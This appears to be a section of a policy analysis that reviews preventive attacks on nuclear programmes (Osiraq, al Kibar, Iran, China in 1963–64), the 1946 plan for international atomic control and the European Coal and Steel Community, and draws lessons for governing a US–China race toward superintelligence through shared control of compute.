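For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs, and few people expected that to last. In the model of preventive war, the United States was therefore the declining power, even though it was the strongest country. Burdette and Demelash think war over AGI is more likely when the stronger country is the one in decline.

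General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons before it became a threat. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of striking first at an enemy that seemed to threaten an air attack became widespread after the war, but leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never striking first.

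Some of the most public calls for war came in 1950, after the first Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly. TIME's *Background For War*, published that year, set out the case. The United States could always build more bombs than the Soviet Union, but 500 would be as decisive as 50,000, and the Russians might soon have a couple of hundred, so American superiority would never be worth as much again. In August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, spoke in favour of a war to compel peace, but the State Department quickly disowned the speech.

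In the same year, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper for President Truman, listed war as one of four possible courses. The paper rejected a surprise attack as repugnant to many Americans and unlikely to work. Atomic bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The prospects had been even worse in mid-1947, when the United States had only about a dozen bombs.

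The Soviet Union had good reason to fear the United States, which had already used the atomic bomb twice, but it had no practical way to reach the American bomb plants. It could have invaded Western Europe, but that would have invited an atomic attack without ending the American monopoly. Building its own bomb, with help from spies, was much safer. China could strike American data centres, but it could also follow the Soviet example and steal the technology. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived.

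### Washington's approach to Moscow about China

In the early 1960s China was about to get the bomb. President Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban treaty was to halt or delay a Chinese weapon. His administration also discussed an attack. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that officials had drawn up plans, although Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions as just talk. One of Kennedy's advisers remembered him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese plants. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that people at a White House meeting in June 1963 discussed an "accidental drop" on the plants, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility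 of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already studied ways to force China into the treaty, from propaganda to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open force alone, because China might retaliate and could later break any treaty signed under pressure. They thought China might back down quickly if the Soviets helped, and that Moscow had more influence over Beijing than Washington did. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, comment that the Chiefs had not understood how deep the split between the two communist powers was.

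Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, outlined a joint campaign that would begin with Soviet persuasion and end with American and Soviet aircraft bombing China. He expected Moscow to demand something in return. The United States was planning a NATO nuclear force that would give West Germany a say in decisions about nuclear weapons, and the Soviets strongly opposed it. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the force, but his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

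In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that the bomb would make China more restrained, since countries without one shouted the loudest. He also refused to isolate Beijing over the test ban while France was rejecting it too. Burr and Richelson think he was trying to avoid a scandal in the communist world, where even a rumour of such talks would have damaged him.

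US officials then considered other options. Taiwan's security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, proposed a commando raid, but Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the plant at Baotou without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would change very little, because American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. It might also provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases, and it could miss undiscovered plants. That September Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test rather than make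 an unprovoked attack alone. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador once more, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

American analysts had expected China to test a plutonium bomb and believed that Baotou was making the plutonium. China instead used enriched uranium from Lanzhou. Months after that plant had begun producing, Robert Johnson thought it might never be finished. Even a fully successful raid on Baotou would have left Lanzhou running. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, because China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power.

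Washington and Moscow were both uneasy about a Chinese bomb, but they did not act together against it, because Moscow cared more about West Germany and about its own standing among communists. The partners in a joint US–China project would face a similar question of whether to act together if a third country tried to build superintelligence by itself.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel has been more willing to use force. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iran had tried to bomb the year before. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then, but Begin would not rely on them to deter Saddam.

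The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Iraq, which was busy fighting Iran, did not hit back at the time. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in revenge, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help.

The effect of the Osiraq raid on Iraq's programme is still disputed. France refused to help further, and one former Israeli prime minister put the delay at up to 15 years. But the political scientist Dan Reiter found that the raid did not delay the programme much and may have sped it up, according to a summary on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because the United States did not know where they were or even that they existed. Reiter's view therefore seems closer to the truth, though nobody knows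 what Iraq would have done with a working Osiraq.

Israel had a clearer success in Syria. In 2007 it asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor at al Kibar, which Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared the political reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel carried out the strike itself that September, before the reactor had started operating. Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders complained.

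Iran was a much harder target. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, doubted that Israel or the United States would attack it. Iran's nuclear sites were scattered and perhaps partly hidden, and it had enough expertise to rebuild without foreign suppliers. Neither country had fought an open war with Iran, but that changed in 2024, when Israel and Iran attacked each other directly. In June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Nine days later American bombers attacked several nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar. The fighting ended in a ceasefire after twelve days.

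*Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, says that Israel incapacitated all three countries' programmes. This seems too strong for Iran. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at months, while the Pentagon later suggested up to two years. Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade.

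### What predicts an attack

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr. By their count, only the attacks on Osiraq and al Kibar took place in peacetime. These two caused modest delays, and the wartime raids generally caused less delay because the attackers missed or did not know where to aim. The attacks that worked best came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify legally.

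Governments have also come close to attacking and then held back. Fuhrmann's survey includes Egyptian plans against Dimona in 1967, a Soviet request for American help against South Africa in the 1970s, and American preparations against North Korea in 1994. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in the same period.

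*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analysed attacks and serious plans to attack from 1941 to 2000 to find out what separates these cases from the many in which nobody considered force. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if they had already fought the target, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. Other researchers reran the study's data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for past violence. This confirms the calculation, but not Fuhrmann and Kreps's judgement about what counts as a serious plan.

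Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that fear of international condemnation seemed to make no difference either. But fear of the military consequences helped to keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and India worried about condemnation. Perhaps these fears matter in some crises, but their effect is too weak to detect across all of them. The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show that a government would ignore the risk of nuclear retaliation.

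The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests clash today. Since China is also autocratic, the statistics fit an American attack on China's AI better than a Chinese attack on America's, which is what critics of an American crash programme fear. Every non-nuclear country on Fuhrmann's list of targets was undemocratic. He argues that governments target autocracies because they expect autocrats to be reckless with a bomb, but Beijing might be just as afraid of superintelligence in American hands.

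The balance of power between the United States and China is a reason to expect peace. *Unfair Fights*, a statistical study of countries whose rivals were seeking nuclear weapons, found that conflict was most likely when a dominant power faced a weak but rising state. Rivals of nearly equal power were not especially likely to fight. Israel and Iraq in 1981 fit the high-risk pattern much better than the United States and China do now.

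### Attacking on suspicion

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was also partly an attempt to stop a nuclear programme, although Iraq no longer had an active one. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, use the invasion to explain why a state might attack without good evidence. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, rather than from economic growth. If rivals can see such an investment, they can deter it by threatening war. If a government can hide the investment, it may hope to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. Because rivals know this, they may attack a country even when it is hiding nothing.

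Suppose a secret programme would do 100 units of harm to a country's rival if it succeeded, and a strike certain to stop it would do the rival 20 units of harm. The rival gains by striking whenever it puts the chance of a secret programme above 20 per cent. At that threshold, four out of five such strikes would hit a country with no programme. If the strike worked only half the time, the threshold would be 40 per cent. Debs and Monteiro also conclude from their own model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against countries that have no programme.

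Superintelligence could make the loss much larger. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, a strike that always works is worthwhile at a suspicion of just 2 per cent. Nuclear retaliation would raise this threshold, to 50 per cent if the attacker expects to lose 500 by striking.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to deter a crash programme through sabotage follows the logic of Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, so it depends on rivals being able to see the programme. AI is also harder to give up than a bomb. Companies build it for profit and it helps the whole economy, so a government under threat might be unwilling to stop them even if everyone could see their work. Even with a joint laboratory, suspicion of a secret programme elsewhere could start a war.

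### From reactors to data centres

Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some reason to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other's AI programme. Most targets were weaker than their attackers, and almost none had nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, so the political scientist Kenneth Waltz went a little too far when he called preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states "hard to imagine". Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, though they missed and the Gulf War had already begun.

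But none of these weapons threatened to remove the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet bomb made America vulnerable, but America could still hit back. Robert Johnson could advise patience in 1964 because he was confident that American forces would still deter China once it had the bomb. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it would not have that confidence. Fearon doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, but no past case shows what leaders do when they believe a rival will disarm them in this way.

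Israel could stop work at Osiraq or al Kibar by destroying one building, but the United States has many large data centres, and copies of a model's weights can survive the loss of any one of them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, but an attacker might only need to delay it. Robert Johnson thought that a delay of four or five years was a poor result for an attack, but in a close race to superintelligence, a few months could let the attacker take the lead.

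Foreign partners did not protect the Osiraq and Bushehr reactors from attack. France had supplied Osiraq for peaceful purposes, under international inspection, and West Germany had helped to build Bushehr, but this did not reassure the attackers, who had no share in either project. An AI project run by an American coalition without China would have the same weakness. If China partly owned the laboratory, it would have something to lose by bombing it.

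## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under an international authority

In March 1946, five American consultants proposed that an international authority, rather than any government, should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make fuel for atomic bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union would have shared ownership of the technology that each most feared in the other's hands. The two governments never agreed to the plan, largely because the United States was already far ahead of the Soviet Union.

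In 1944, before the bomb had been built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating over international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, give four reasons why such radical plans were taken seriously after Hiroshima: the bomb frightened people, the war had discredited ordinary politics, governments were already building new international bodies, and atomic scientists campaigned hard. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries, including both superpowers, and asked it for proposals.

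The US government needed its own proposal, so a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, recruited a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency, led the board, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) signed the resulting document, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report. General Groves, who had argued for destroying unfriendly countries' atomic plants, sat on Acheson's committee and signed the letter recommending the report for consideration.

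### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants unanimously gave up the obvious plan they had started with, a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and send inspectors to enforce the ban.

Inspection would be difficult because making atomic power and making bombs require mostly the same steps. A reactor that generates electricity can also produce plutonium, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. The technology was also changing fast. Inspectors can't look for a factory if they don't know the principle it works on, and an agency that only policed other people's work would soon fall behind them.

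The consultants thought the human problems were even worse. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists and probably even students were working. Able scientists would not want such a dreary job, and Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent the prying as much as anyone. Any country that suspected a neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

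### An authority that owns the dangerous work

The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would also run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Everyone else would be banned from these activities, whatever the purpose. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light" in itself, and nobody would have to work out what the uranium was for.

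The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Rich deposits of it seemed to occur only under special geological conditions. Whoever controlled uranium therefore controlled every later stage of producing atomic energy. Thorium can also be turned into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start with.

The Authority would also do all research on atomic explosives, even though it was meant to prevent atomic war. The consultants thought only the best-informed organisation in the world could recognise a new route to the bomb. Interesting research would also attract good staff, who could notice a lot about a country's atomic work while helping with it.

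Countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations. The consultants thought that about half of all atomic power could be in national hands. These power stations would use "denatured" fuel that the Authority had treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. Even so, the report warned that a country might turn the fuel from one such power station into a few bombs within two or three years.

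The Authority would still need to carry out some inspections. Its geologists would need to enter any region that might contain uranium. If the Authority suspected a secret plant elsewhere, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in. The consultants suggested this as one possibility and did not say what would happen if the country refused.

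### Spreading the plants among countries

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. Other countries could rely on American good intentions or build bombs themselves. The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would have a big advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

The Authority was not expected to defend its property, because a UN guard could offer little more than token resistance to the army of the country where a plant stood. If that country seized the plant, other countries would be warned and could take over the plants on their own soil. In the model of preventive war, that response limits the shift in power even after one side breaks its promise.

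Spreading the plants among countries was meant as a safeguard, but it would also have brought every host closer to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months. The safeguard would also have given less protection against a country that had prepared in secret. If such a country needed six months to make a bomb after seizing its plant and the others needed 12, it would have had a monopoly for half a year. Countries without a plant would have had to hope that a friendly host acted for them.

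### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed Baruch to represent the United States on the new Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the proposals for the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and the spreading of plants among countries. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining.

Baruch's most conspicuous addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as seizing a plant or possessing a bomb illegally. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the agreement. He argued that if a seizure gave only a year's warning, there would be no time for a long debate.

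Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably not worth fighting over. The only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat whatever the Security Council decided. The Soviet Union had more reason to care about the veto, because without it Moscow could expect to lose most votes. On 19 June, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in favour of the American approach, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946).

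Baruch was also firmer about the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system of control, including the punishments, was working. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of raw materials much earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could withdraw. The problem predated Baruch, since the consultants had also made raw materials the Authority's first job and had left open when American bomb-making would end.

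### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and a committee of the Commission would work on ways to enforce the ban.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
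| Punishment | Left largely open | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Go at a stage to be negotiated | Go once controls and penalties work | Go within three months |

Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have lost its whole advantage before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme, because only it had any bombs to destroy. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, describes Gromyko in July 1946 defending each country's right to punish violations itself as a matter of sovereignty. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

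The Soviet position did move a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the change using documents from Stalin's files. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the idea on 9 November.

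This did not settle the dispute. A letter attached to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that a working committee could not agree on a Mexican amendment to stop governments using a veto to obstruct inspections. The inspection issue was arguably more important than the argument about punishment, because other countries can respond to a violation they have discovered without the Security Council's permission, but they may never discover one if the suspect can keep inspectors out.

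On 30 December the Commission approved the report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council asked for another report. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, follows the talks to their end. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

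### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin was going to build the bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished their report. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from benefiting politically from its monopoly.

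This is strong evidence, though starting a programme does not prove that Stalin would have refused every deal. The United States also kept building bombs while it negotiated. Gromyko also based his judgement on Stalin's understanding that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so the Soviet decision was partly a response to the American one.

Washington had its own reasons for keeping the bomb. According to *International Control*, a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, American leaders feared the Soviet army in Europe while their own troops were going home. The bomb compensated for the troops' departure, and an agreement on atomic energy would not have reduced the Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Wu faults Washington for relying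 too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs.

The third obstacle was the closed Soviet system. A uranium survey would have sent foreign geologists across a country that kept even ordinary industrial facts secret. Moscow had military as well as political reasons to object. Attackers have often missed nuclear sites because they did not know where to aim, and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have learned from a survey where many of the Soviet sites were. If it had then left the agreement, the Soviet Union would have been easier to attack than before it signed.

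Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. That seems right, because even if Baruch had dropped his demand about the veto, Stalin would still have wanted a bomb and Truman would still have wanted to keep his. But the causes were connected, since Soviet secrecy made Americans less willing to disarm, and American bombs made secrecy more valuable to the Soviets.

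The plan was never tried, so whether it would have prevented war is unknown. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war without the Authority, and they might have done so with it. But the Authority might also have collapsed in a crisis and set off a race to seize its plants.

### Who goes first

The order of the steps was a more basic problem than the veto. The country in the lead must give up its advantage before it can fully trust the verification, and the country that is behind must accept inspection before it has caught up. Baruch's proposed order put most of the early risk on the Soviet Union, while Gromyko's put most of it on the United States.

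In 1946 neither government had much confidence in the other, and an example with invented numbers shows why each wanted the other to act first. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 50 to each country. If the follower opens its territory first and the leader then walks away, the follower loses 20, so it should go first only if it thinks the leader is more than 29 per cent likely to keep its word (20 divided by 70). If the leader disarms first and the follower has a secret programme, the leader loses 100, so it needs to be more than 67 per cent sure of the follower (100 divided by 150).

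Agreements of this kind usually proceed in stages so that neither side risks much at once. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, suggested starting with an exchange of basic research, then introducing inspections and sharing more practical knowledge, and finally converting the bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department soon loosened this plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. The UN General Assembly also told its Atomic Energy Commission to work in stages, each of which should build confidence for the next.

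But stages don't remove the problem, because some steps are much larger than others. A country can hand over half of its bombs and still be the only one that has any. It loses its monopoly only when it gives up the last few, and by then a small hidden stock on the other side would matter a great deal.

Some steps also cannot be reversed. Barnard and his fellow consultants separated the American lead into knowledge and physical plants. If the agreement broke down, the United States could take back its plants, since they would still be on American soil, but it could not make other countries forget what they had learned. Acheson's committee estimated that even the facts needed for the negotiations might cut as much as a year from a capable country's five-year bomb programme. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway, probably within five to twenty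 years, and it ended less than three and a half years after they signed their report.

Once both sides had bombs, the Soviet position on whether the ban or the controls should come first changed. In January 1952, according to an American chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, Moscow proposed that both take effect at the same time. The two sides remained apart because Moscow still wanted limits on what the control body could do. But the change fits the idea that the order is hardest to settle while one side is far ahead, which is a reason to negotiate over AI before anyone has a monopoly.

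### Uranium and compute

An authority for AI would need something to control, as the 1946 plan would have controlled uranium, and the best candidate is compute. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, RAND, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. AI that depends on large data centres fits this description for now, though *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers) warns that advanced chips may not limit AI progress for long.

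Even if compute remains scarce, clear signs of a violation would be harder to find than under the 1946 plan. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an authority could treat any unauthorised mine as a violation, whereas data centres have many ordinary uses, such as running banks, hospitals and online shops. An AI authority could ban large unregistered clusters of chips, but it would still have to find out what people were training on the registered ones. This is close to the kind of inspection the consultants thought hopeless. Software might do some of the work that would have taken 300 inspectors, provided both sides trusted it.

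AI's civilian value also makes international ownership harder. The Authority would have taken over a new industry that governments already controlled, whereas an AI authority would have to take the leading systems from private companies that already sell them around the world.

The 1946 safeguards would also be weaker for AI because models can be copied. A country that seized a plutonium plant would get only that plant and the material inside, while a country that copied a model's weights could run them on any suitable computers it had. Some plans for a coalition AI project would spread data centres among the members, much as the consultants wanted to spread reactors. If every host already had the same weights and similar amounts of compute, none would gain an advantage by seizing the weights. But each extra host would be another place where an outsider could steal the model.

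Speed may be the most important difference between atomic weapons and AI. A country that got the bomb six months before the others would lose much of its advantage once they had it too. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues consider, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress. Other countries might have seized their own data centres by then and still be unable to catch up.

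## The European Coal and Steel Community

On 9 May 1950, four years after the American plan for international control of atomic energy, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and West German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other European countries could also join. Coal and steel were also used to make weapons, and this plan, unlike the American one, went into effect. According to the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, the pool would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The two countries had fought three wars in the previous eighty years and have not fought since.

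The European Coal and Steel Community is the strongest historical case for shared development. Former enemies pooled the coal and steel they needed for war and stayed at peace, though it is much harder to show that the pooling caused this.

### The dispute over the Ruhr

After the war France wanted international ownership of the mines and steelworks of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to keep its resources out of a future German war effort and stop German industry from regaining its dominance. The United States and Britain wanted the Ruhr to supply Western Europe's recovery, and in November 1947 they put a German administration in charge of the mines. CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr* describes the compromise. From September 1949 an authority run by the Western allies divided the region's coal, coke and steel between German use and export. The United States, Britain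 and France had three votes each, and at first a British officer represented Germany.

Most Germans saw this authority as occupation under another name. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wanted it to cover the French, Belgian and Luxembourg industrial regions too. The French were also dissatisfied, because the Americans and British dominated it. Jean Monnet, who ran France's planning commission and designed the Schuman Plan, thought France was about to lose the argument over German steel as well. Acheson (1950), in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, summarised a memorandum for the French cabinet in which Monnet's group predicted that Germany would seek to raise its steel capacity to 14 million tons, and that France would resist but eventually have to give way to the Americans.

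This was a commitment problem, because West Germany was the rising state and nobody could be sure how it would behave once the occupation ended. Monnet proposed replacing controls that were bound to lapse with permanent ones that also applied to France, and doing so while the occupiers still had something to trade.

### What the High Authority could do

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty in April 1951, and the High Authority started work in August 1952. It had nine members, no more than two from any one country, who decided by majority and could not take instructions from governments. CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) contains its main powers over firms:

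| Aim | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| See what firms were doing | Demand information and send inspectors with the powers of national tax officials | Fines for evasion of at most 1 per cent of annual turnover, plus daily penalties |
| Steer investment | Make firms submit their plans in advance, and publish an opinion | Could cut off outside funding only if a plan relied on forbidden subsidies or discrimination |
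| Cut output in a slump | Set production quotas | Needed the agreement of a council of national ministers |
| Share out supplies in a shortage | Divide coal and steel among countries, wherever they were produced | Only if the ministers could not agree unanimously on a division |

A firm that could pay for a new steelworks itself could build one even if the High Authority objected. The High Authority could impose a real but small penalty on a government that broke the treaty. If two thirds of the ministers agreed, it could withhold money it owed that country and let the other members retaliate economically.

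The High Authority owned no mines or steelworks, and the treaty left ownership as it was. The 1946 plan would have gone much further by making an international body the owner of every dangerous plant. An AI equivalent of the Community would be closer to joint rules with a common regulator than to a joint laboratory.

Inspectors could have seen a large expansion of German steelmaking, but modest rearmament would have been much harder to find in the figures. A thousand tanks of 45 tons each contain at most 45,000 tons of steel, about 0.3 per cent of the output Monnet expected from Germany.

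France gained access to German coal on the same terms as German firms and some say over how Germany's industry grew. In return, it was prepared to lose some of its own coal industry. One of Monnet's deputies thought that perhaps a fifth of French coal capacity might have to close. West Germany gained equal status and an end to controls that applied only to it. The British Foreign Office's cabinet paper *Schuman Plan* (1951) reported that France would propose abolishing the Ruhr authority and the limits on German steel once the treaty was in force.

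### How far it constrained steel and arms

The High Authority was weak in practice. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call the Community "mainly a paper tiger". Governments kept helping their own steel firms, often against the rules. France controlled domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty, and efforts to break up Germany's concentrated steel industry had petered out by 1958. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that firms ignored its pricing rules more often than they followed them. It then tried to allow deviations of up to 2.5 per cent, but the Community's court ruled this illegal. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked governments to declare a crisis so that it could act, but France, Germany and Italy refused.

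The governments did not agree to compulsory steel quotas until 1981. Alter and Steinberg think they agreed then partly because the treaty would expire in 2002, so the extra powers could not become permanent. An expiry date might also make it easier for governments to give power to a joint AI body, though each side would know when the other's promises would end.

The shortage the founders feared never arrived, partly because American coal became cheap and plentiful, so nobody found out whether Germany would have let the High Authority send scarce Ruhr coal to France. The historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote, judged the Community's economic impact slight, but credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe. These judgements are compatible, because a weak institution can still settle a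 dispute if both sides accept it as the settlement.

The Community had even less effect on weapons. In talks in May 1951, French officials said that limits on steel capacity should end, but that the occupying powers' Military Security Board would still control how finished German steel was used (Foreign Office, 1951). A year later, Adenauer was negotiating limits on German missiles as part of a planned European Defence Community, according to the Foreign Office's *Germany* (1952). The French parliament rejected that plan in 1954, and West Germany rearmed inside NATO instead, after promising not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

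Monnet's group meant the pool to let Germany grow stronger without frightening France, not to keep Germany disarmed. According to Acheson's telegram, a senior member of the group said the pool could make arms production more efficient if France had to rearm. He added, as his personal view, that France would have no reason to oppose German rearmament once the pool had removed the fear of German aggression. The claim that the pool would make war "materially impossible" was therefore an exaggeration from the start.

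### Other reasons for peace

France and West Germany had many other reasons not to fight. American, British and French forces were still occupying West Germany when the High Authority opened, and about a quarter of a million American troops were there in the mid-1950s. The division of Germany had left the western state with some 50 million people, down from nearly 70 million in Germany before the war and closer to France's 42 million. Both governments feared the Soviet army. Both countries were democracies with fast-growing economies, and France had nuclear weapons from 1960.

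These conditions overlapped too closely in the Franco-German case to separate their effects, but other pairs of countries help a little. Britain and West Germany stayed at peace even though Britain did not join the Community until 1973, so membership was not necessary for peace. Greece and Turkey had both been in NATO since 1952 and still came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, so an American alliance was not always enough. Democracy had not been enough in 1923, when French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr even though Germany had an elected government.

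American power probably explains most of the peace in the 1950s. The Community helped more politically than militarily, by giving France an acceptable way to let the occupation end. Without it, Washington would probably have lifted the limits on German steel anyway, leaving France resentful and afraid. A Franco-German war would still have been very unlikely while American troops stood between the two countries.

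### Euratom

In 1957 the same six countries signed a treaty creating Euratom, which was meant to do for nuclear energy what the Community was doing for coal and steel. Euratom had stronger formal powers than the Community. It owned the plutonium and enriched uranium in civilian use, and its supply agency had the exclusive right to sign contracts for nuclear fuel. But its inspectors could not track material that a government had set aside for defence, and France was already working towards the bomb it tested in 1960.

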